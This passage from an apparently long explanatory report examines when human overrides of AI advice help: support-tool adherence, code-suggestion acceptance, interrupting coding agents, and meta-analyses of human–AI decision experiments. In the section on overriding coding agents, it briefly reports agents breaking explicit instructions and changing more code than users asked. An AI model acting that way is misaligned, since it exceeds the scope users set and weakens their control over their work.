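When software failures shut the tool down for a few minutes or hours, workers with high initial adherence still finished chats faster than they had before they ever used it, while workers with low initial adherence didn't. The close followers seem to have learned from the suggestions, since a tool that only saved typing would be unlikely to help them while it was down. But the failures were rare, the estimates are noisy, and workers had still chosen for themselves how closely to follow the tool, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

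A firmer answer would require encouraging a random group of workers to follow more suggestions. Even that experiment wouldn't show whether people's overrides improved on the tool, because the company never let the tool answer customers alone.

### Experience lowered both adherence and benefit

Workers who had been in the job for more than a year when they got the tool initially followed about 30% of its suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months' experience. With the tool, people in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience solved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly.

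Newcomers follow more suggestions and also have more to learn, which could therefore explain part of the link between adherence and gains. The researchers adjusted for the improvement that normally comes with time in the job, but this doesn't account for the tool's greater value to newcomers. Still, a gap of seven percentage points is small compared with the spread between individual workers, so experience probably explains only a little of the link.

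The experienced workers had good reason to ignore many suggestions. The tool was trained on the company's best chats, so beginners could learn much more from it than experts, who already knew most of what it suggested. The least skilled fifth of workers became 36% more productive, while the most skilled fifth didn't improve significantly. Yet workers of different skill levels followed similar shares of the suggestions. A manager who set the same adherence target for everyone would be asking the best workers to follow advice that slightly worsened their chats.

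### Accepted code and finished work

Code-completion tools suggest the next few words or lines to a programmer. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) defines the *acceptance rate* as the share of displayed suggestions that the programmer accepts, and reports a rate of 27% for GitHub Copilot. It links use of the tool to productivity, but it measured productivity by surveying programmers about how productive they felt. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) found that acceptance of Copilot's suggestions rose over several months. It took this as a sign that the tool's effect on productivity was growing, and also cited programmers' own statements.

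In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks with Cursor, an AI code editor. The developers thought they had become 20% more productive, but the tasks took 19% longer, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026). *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code generations and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code. Reviewing code they then rejected may have contributed to the slowdown. The tool was also much less capable than later agents.

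Most studies of measured output compare people with and without access to a tool. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites field experiments by Cui and colleagues in which AI raised output by 26% on average, and by more among developers newer to their jobs. The larger gain for newer developers fits the pattern among support workers, but the result doesn't show whether developers who accepted more suggestions produced more.

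The closest evidence on that comes from a study of GitHub, where many programmers store their code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) reports the study's estimate that programmers save 2.4% more *commits* (sets of changes) per quarter when AI use rises to 30%. The estimate relies on software that guesses which code an AI wrote. A high share of AI code isn't the same as a high acceptance rate, since one programmer may accept a few long suggestions and another many short ones. More commits also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

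### What later edits do to the acceptance rate

*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) counts a suggestion as strongly accepted only if the user changes less than half of it, because programmers can accept a suggestion and delete it soon after. By this measure, users accepted 49.1% of the tool's suggestions.

Counting later edits can reverse a comparison between two programmers. Suppose Lena and Omar each see 100 suggestions. Lena accepts 40, but she deletes 15 of them, rewrites most of another 10 and keeps the other 15. Omar accepts 25 and keeps 22 almost unchanged. Lena has the higher acceptance rate, but Omar keeps more suggestions. Lena may still have benefited if the code she rewrote gave her a useful start.

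The acceptance rate also depends on which suggestions are counted. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports a 22% acceptance rate for Meta's tool, counting only suggestions that stayed on the screen for at least 750 milliseconds. Including suggestions that disappeared before anyone could read them would make programmers look more resistant to the tool than they were.

In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), acceptance was more common among developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. The tool may be consistently more useful to these developers, or they may accept suggestions out of habit.

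Keeping more AI code doesn't always mean the code is better. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents on public projects. About 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code and 56% where people and agents both contributed. But the first group introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, about three times the second group's 0.15. The tasks and programmers differed, so weaker checking may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company that rewarded programmers for keeping more of the agent's code could end up with less secure software.

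### Overriding an agent that takes many steps

A coding agent can read files, edit them and run commands, repeating these steps until it finishes or needs help. A *turn* starts with the user's message and ends when the agent stops. During a turn, the user may refuse permission for an action or interrupt the agent. Afterwards, the user may tell the agent to fix or undo its work, or change the code by hand without telling the agent.

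These interventions have different denominators, so there is no single override rate. The table combines figures from Baumann and colleagues with usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| What the user does | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses permission for an action (Anthropic) | Permission requests | 3% |
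| Rejects a proposed plan (Anthropic) | Plans | 39% |
| Interrupts the agent (Baumann and colleagues) | Turns | 4.5% |
| Corrects or rejects its work, or reports a failure (Baumann and colleagues) | Turns | 45.7% |

Counting only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of the resistance that Baumann and colleagues recorded. Users rarely refuse permission requests, so refusals alone would suggest that they almost always agree with the agent. Most of these requests probably concern harmless commands, though users may also approve them without reading them.

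Users may interrupt an agent that hasn't made a mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user wanted to add missing technical context or make a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. When developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) explained why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked.

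It can also be unclear what would make an override correct, because a programmer decides what the program should do, whereas a bail judge and an algorithm both try to predict the same behaviour. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied breakdowns between developers and agents in 20,574 sessions. The most common kind, at 38%, was the agent breaking an explicit instruction. If someone asks for a small change and the agent rewrites the whole file, stopping it is justified even if the new file works.

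### Why experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt more

Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

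Both can rise because people start checking later in the process. Suppose an agent is about to edit the wrong file. A new user who reviews every action refuses the request, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent proceed, notices the wrong file on the screen and stops it. The two users object to the same mistake, but only the experienced user's objection counts as an interruption.

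The total number of interventions can fall while interruptions rise. For example, over 100 sessions with four turns and 20 permission requests per session, a user who refuses 3% of requests and interrupts 5% of turns would intervene 80 times, with 60 refusals and 20 interruptions. A user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns would intervene only 36 times. Anthropic didn't publish a combined count for users at each level of experience, so we don't know whether total interventions rise or fall with experience.

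Anthropic thinks experienced users are watching actively and have learned when to step in. That is plausible, but the company notes that these users may also be attempting harder tasks. People who continue for hundreds of sessions probably differ from those who soon give up, so the figures may not show how one person changes. The old default settings also pushed newcomers towards reviewing each step.

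Anthropic changed that default in August 2026. New sessions on most individual and team plans now start in a mode where software, rather than the user, checks the actions. New users will therefore refuse fewer actions whatever they think of the agent, and anyone comparing their records with older ones would need to allow for this.

Experience with a job and experience with a tool can have different effects. Long-serving support workers followed fewer suggestions at first, then more as they got used to the tool. According to Anthropic's study, Sarkar (2025) found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code from agents. So it isn't safe to assume that experienced users override more, which is a separate question from whether their overrides are better.

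### Do people who interrupt more get better results?

Several 2026 studies report both interventions and success, but none discussed here compares success at different interruption rates for the same task, session length and model.

Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less may not have caused the improvement, since better models would both succeed more often and need fewer corrections, and staff may have become better at giving instructions. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude judged which ones succeeded.

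Baumann and colleagues examined the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings. Many had failed because the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful. In these sessions, the interruption partly determines the rating, since unfinished work looks unsuccessful even if the user stopped for a good reason. The data also omit many sessions in which people abandoned all the agent's work, because the logging tool saves a session only when the programmer commits code.

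Tang and colleagues offer only weak evidence in favour of intervening. Users had explicitly corrected the agent in 91% of the breakdowns that the records showed being resolved. But the study counted a breakdown only if the user had pushed back, so this figure was almost certain to be high. Only about 9% of the breakdowns had a visible resolution.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions and compares people doing similar work of similar value in the same month. Sessions met its strictest standard of success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice, and 28% to 33% when the user seemed to have at least intermediate expertise. Claude treated a tendency to correct the agent as one sign of expertise, but the study also counted users' objections as evidence that a session was going badly. The same correction could therefore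 raise the user's expertise rating and add to the signs of failure, and the study doesn't separate the effect of correcting the agent from the effect of knowing the subject.

Useful interruptions could look harmful if users interrupt hard tasks more often than easy ones. Suppose agents succeed on 90% of easy tasks whether or not anyone interrupts, and an interruption raises success on hard tasks from 40% to 60%. If users interrupt 10 of 100 easy tasks and 70 of 100 hard ones, agents will succeed on 64% of interrupted tasks and 78% of uninterrupted ones, even though interrupting never lowers the chance of success. In Anthropic's autonomy study, users did interrupt more on complex tasks.

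Longer sessions cause a similar problem because they contain more chances to interrupt. Adjusting for length is also difficult. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that longer runs were linked to either success or failure, depending on whether the researchers held constant the agent or the difficulty of the task. An interruption can also shorten a session, in which case adjusting for length would remove part of the interruption's effect.

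Some laboratory studies avoid these problems by running the same task with and without a disruption. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how web-browsing agents perform when a user changes the goal partway through. *Switch-SWE* (2026) found that coding agents completed 11.5 percentage points fewer tasks when they had to switch to other unfinished work and come back. This suggests that a badly timed change of task can hurt performance, but these studies don't test corrections, such as stopping an agent from editing the wrong file.

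A coding agent is easier to study than a bail court in one respect, because a company can copy its work. When a user interrupts, the company could save the files and the conversation, then let a copy continue in an isolated environment without the correction. Reviewers who didn't know which version was which could compare the two results. This would estimate how the average interruption affects the result, but not whether users who interrupt often do better than those who rarely do.

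## What pooled experiments say about adding human judgement to an algorithm

Laboratory experiments can compare people alone, an algorithm alone and people who see the algorithm's advice on the same cases. Pooling many such experiments gives the broadest evidence on whether overrides help on average, and some experiments also show whether people override in the right cases. Most report averages for whole groups of participants, so they provide much less evidence on whether frequent overriders do worse than rare ones.

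### When people improve on the algorithm

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A *g* of −0.23 means people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the baseline.

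| People with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, tasks that create content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

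The last two rows matter most for overriding, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. When the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, so people's changes did harm on average. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than both people alone and the AI alone, so their changes helped.

Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so they would have done better by always accepting it. People asked to classify pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice.

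Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the algorithm. Part of the pattern could occur without that skill. When there are only two options, the more accurate party is right in more than half of the disagreements, so a person who is more accurate than the algorithm would improve on its results even by overriding it in a random selection of those cases. But the bird classifiers must also have judged well when to defer to the algorithm, since ignoring its advice entirely would have left them at 81% accuracy.

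Real differences between experiments, rather than sampling error, account for 98% of the variation in their results, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. The comparison is also slightly biased against combining humans and algorithms, because researchers compare the combination with whichever of the two scored higher alone, and the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck.

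Most of these experiments predate the current generation of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

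The second figure is less secure because only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so some of the agents' mistakes may remain. Still, newer AI doesn't seem to have made people's changes more useful on average. In decision tasks, the AI alone was significantly better than people alone, the situation in which overrides did harm in the older experiments.

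### Following correct and incorrect advice

An average can't show whether people lose accuracy by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice. Researchers call these under-reliance and over-reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains. To separate them, let *c* be the share of correct recommendations that an operator follows and *w* the share of incorrect ones. If the algorithm's accuracy is *a* and there are two options, then

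override rate = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*).

Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an operator follows 95% of its correct recommendations and 60% of its incorrect ones. She rejects 4 of the 80 correct recommendations and 8 of the 20 incorrect ones, so she overrides the algorithm in 12% of cases. She is right in 84% of all cases (76 + 8), which beats the algorithm even though she accepts most of its mistakes. The table compares her with three other operators who use the same algorithm.

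| Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed | Override rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 12% | 84% |
| 88% | 88% | 12% | 72.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 24% | 88% |
| 80% | 60% | 24% | 72% |

The best and worst of the four have the same override rate.

The rates at which people follow correct and incorrect advice often move together. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people with the most detailed display followed 77% of the correct advice and 65% of the incorrect advice, compared with 68% and 56% for people with the simplest display.

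*Beyond AI advice* measures similar rates in ten data sets with about 41,000 decisions, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and members of the public looking for faked videos. It counts only cases where a person's own answer differed from the AI's. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

Figures from a workplace log would be much higher, because people agreed with the AI from the start in about two-thirds of cases. If those cases count as following, the published averages imply that people followed roughly 82% of the correct advice and 55% of the incorrect advice. They would have overridden about 24% of the advice and been right in about 74% of all cases, compared with 69% for people alone and 77% for the AI alone.

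### How readily people accept advice

*Beyond AI advice* distinguishes between people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and their general readiness to accept advice. Both affect the override rate.

Under the paper's model, the people in these data sets would override less and be more accurate if they leaned towards the AI's answer as strongly as they had leaned towards their own, with no change in their ability to spot its errors. They would accept 80% of the correct advice they disagreed with and 66% of the incorrect advice. Their override rate would fall from about 24% to 9%, and their accuracy would rise from about 74% to 77%. So frequent overriders can do worse than rare ones who are equally good at spotting errors, if the algorithm is more accurate than its users. A readiness to override can help when the users are more accurate.

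The researchers found no systematic difference between low and high performers in how much advice they accepted, even though weaker performers have more to gain from it. A participant's readiness to override was therefore a poor sign of skill.

*Beyond AI advice* proposes that a person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, so nobody has to judge the AI's advice. If they agree, the decision stands. Otherwise, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this arrangement by combining judgements that people had already made. In all ten data sets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points.

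When the AI was right in a disagreement, the tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people who saw its advice. They rejected its errors less often (47% compared with 80%), but disagreements where the AI was wrong were less common. The arrangement also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain in accuracy came from extra labour. It did worse than advice with explanations in three versions of a task where people alone were right only 51% of the time, because the tie-breakers were almost guessing.

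### Why people use advice badly

Even experts can misjudge how much an algorithm's prediction adds to what they know. Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment with radiologists, varying whether they saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions didn't consistently help. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

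Counting the same evidence twice makes people too confident. Suppose a disease is 50% likely before the scan, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI has analysed the same shadow and also gives 80%. A radiologist who treats its result as new evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If the threshold for treatment is 90%, she will treat a patient she should not have treated.

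In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that this mistake can make people worse off with an informative AI than without it. When the person and the AI draw on mostly different evidence, the AI's advice helps even people who make the mistake. When the evidence overlaps moderately, a weak AI does harm but a strong one can help. When it overlaps heavily, the best choice is to use either the person alone or the AI alone.

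Something similar can happen when people get advice from several AI systems. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with advice from two systems. When a team's first answer was right, the advice misled the team in only 1.7% of cases on average, but in more than 10% of cases when both systems gave the same wrong answer. Agreement between two systems is weaker evidence than it looks if they tend to make the same mistakes.

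A better algorithm can also make people less careful. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each, with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time on the résumés, were more likely to accept its choice automatically, and assessed the résumés less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

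Dell'Acqua's result seems to point the opposite way from the field evidence on hiring because the studies compare different things. Hoffman and colleagues compared recruiters who used the same test and found that those who overrode it more made worse hires. Dell'Acqua changed the quality of the advice, and with it the effort that people made. Overriding too much and checking too little can both lower the quality of hiring.

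People may also reject a useful algorithm altogether if they can't change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people according to how accurately they forecast outcomes such as students' test scores. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. They were much more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

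The gain came from people using the model at all, and isn't evidence that their adjustments improved its forecasts. Suppose the model misses by 18 points on average and a participant's own forecasts miss by 25. If she can move each of the model's forecasts by up to 2 points, her average miss can't exceed 20. Even if she overrides every forecast and makes each one worse, she still does better than she would without the model. A company could accept some slightly harmful overrides if banning them would make staff abandon the model.

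### Recommendations that leave room for what people know

An algorithm's designer can also influence where people override it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested this with a hiring game in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. The figures here come from the paper's November 2026 version. The 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. They could see which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had access only to the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. A chart showed participants how job and type together determined whether an applicant was good.

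All the engineers were good, so participants needed no help judging them. Participants were much less sure about sales applicants, 60% of whom were good, and communications applicants, 40% of whom were good. An algorithm that knew only the personality type and a person who knew only the job could each get at most 76% of decisions right.

The researchers compared two algorithms that each made a recommendation for every applicant. The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring applicants of a given type if at least half of them were good. The "complementary" algorithm applied the same rule but excluded engineers from the calculation. Their recommendations differed only for type E. Most type E applicants were good, but most of the non-engineers among them were bad, so the complementary algorithm recommended rejecting all type E applicants. Its design relied on participants to hire the engineers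 anyway.

| | Overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 19.7% | 76.2% |
| Complementary | 25.6% | 81.6% |

Participants overrode the complementary algorithm more often and made better decisions with it. The study's figures imply that its recommendations would have been right 72% of the time if followed without change, compared with 76% for the predictive algorithm's. The accuracy identity then puts the share of overrides that were right at about 69% with the complementary algorithm and about 50% with the predictive one. This share was higher because the complementary algorithm made its errors where people could easily spot them, not because participants had become more skilful.

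Two other versions sometimes gave no recommendation and left the participant to decide. With the more elaborate one, a perfectly rational person could in theory have got 24 of the 25 decisions right. Participants using it got 80.1% right, which was not statistically distinguishable from the result with the simpler complementary design. Of the 961 people who received recommendations, 376 gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits of the new designs were clearer among the rest.

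A real employer would find this harder, because the researchers knew exactly what participants could see and which applicants were good. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a designer could instead study people's unaided decisions and make recommendations only where people often go wrong. But records of past decisions usually don't include how the rejected options would have turned out. The designer would also have to assume that people are at least as likely to accept a recommendation when it corrects a mistake as when it causes one.

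### Paid participants and working operators

Most participants have little chance to learn how good the algorithm is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

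People who got both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice tended to do better than both people alone and the AI alone (*g* = 0.30), although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Those who got explanations without feedback did clearly worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). No study randomly varied feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Still, operators who regularly see results might override better than these participants did.

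Experiments without feedback may represent many operators' jobs fairly well, because operators such as the hotline workers and the recruiters in Hoffman and colleagues' study rarely see results either. These experiments represent demand planning less well, at least where planners can see how their adjustments turned out.

Online participants may also care less or know less than people doing the job. In the 2026 synthesis, people recruited from online task platforms benefited less from AI than other participants, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. *Beyond AI advice* gives some evidence that the problem also affects professionals. Among dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's advice brought no further improvement, while the tie-breaking arrangement raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

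In many experiments, the person and the AI judge the same photograph or review, so the person has no extra information. These experiments could underestimate how much human judgement adds when merchants know about a competitor's campaign or doctors can examine the patient. Researchers also choose the cases, and for the experiments with book and beer reviews they picked 50 of each on which the AI was about as accurate as people. An operator whose algorithm is rarely wrong would have far fewer mistakes worth correcting, and might stop looking for them.

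Participants in the hiring game also had far less at stake than judges and doctors do if an override goes wrong. They received $2.04 and could earn another $2 if one randomly chosen decision was correct. Higher stakes can change how often people override an algorithm without changing how well they recognise its mistakes, so override rates from these experiments are a poor guide to the rates an organisation should expect from its staff.
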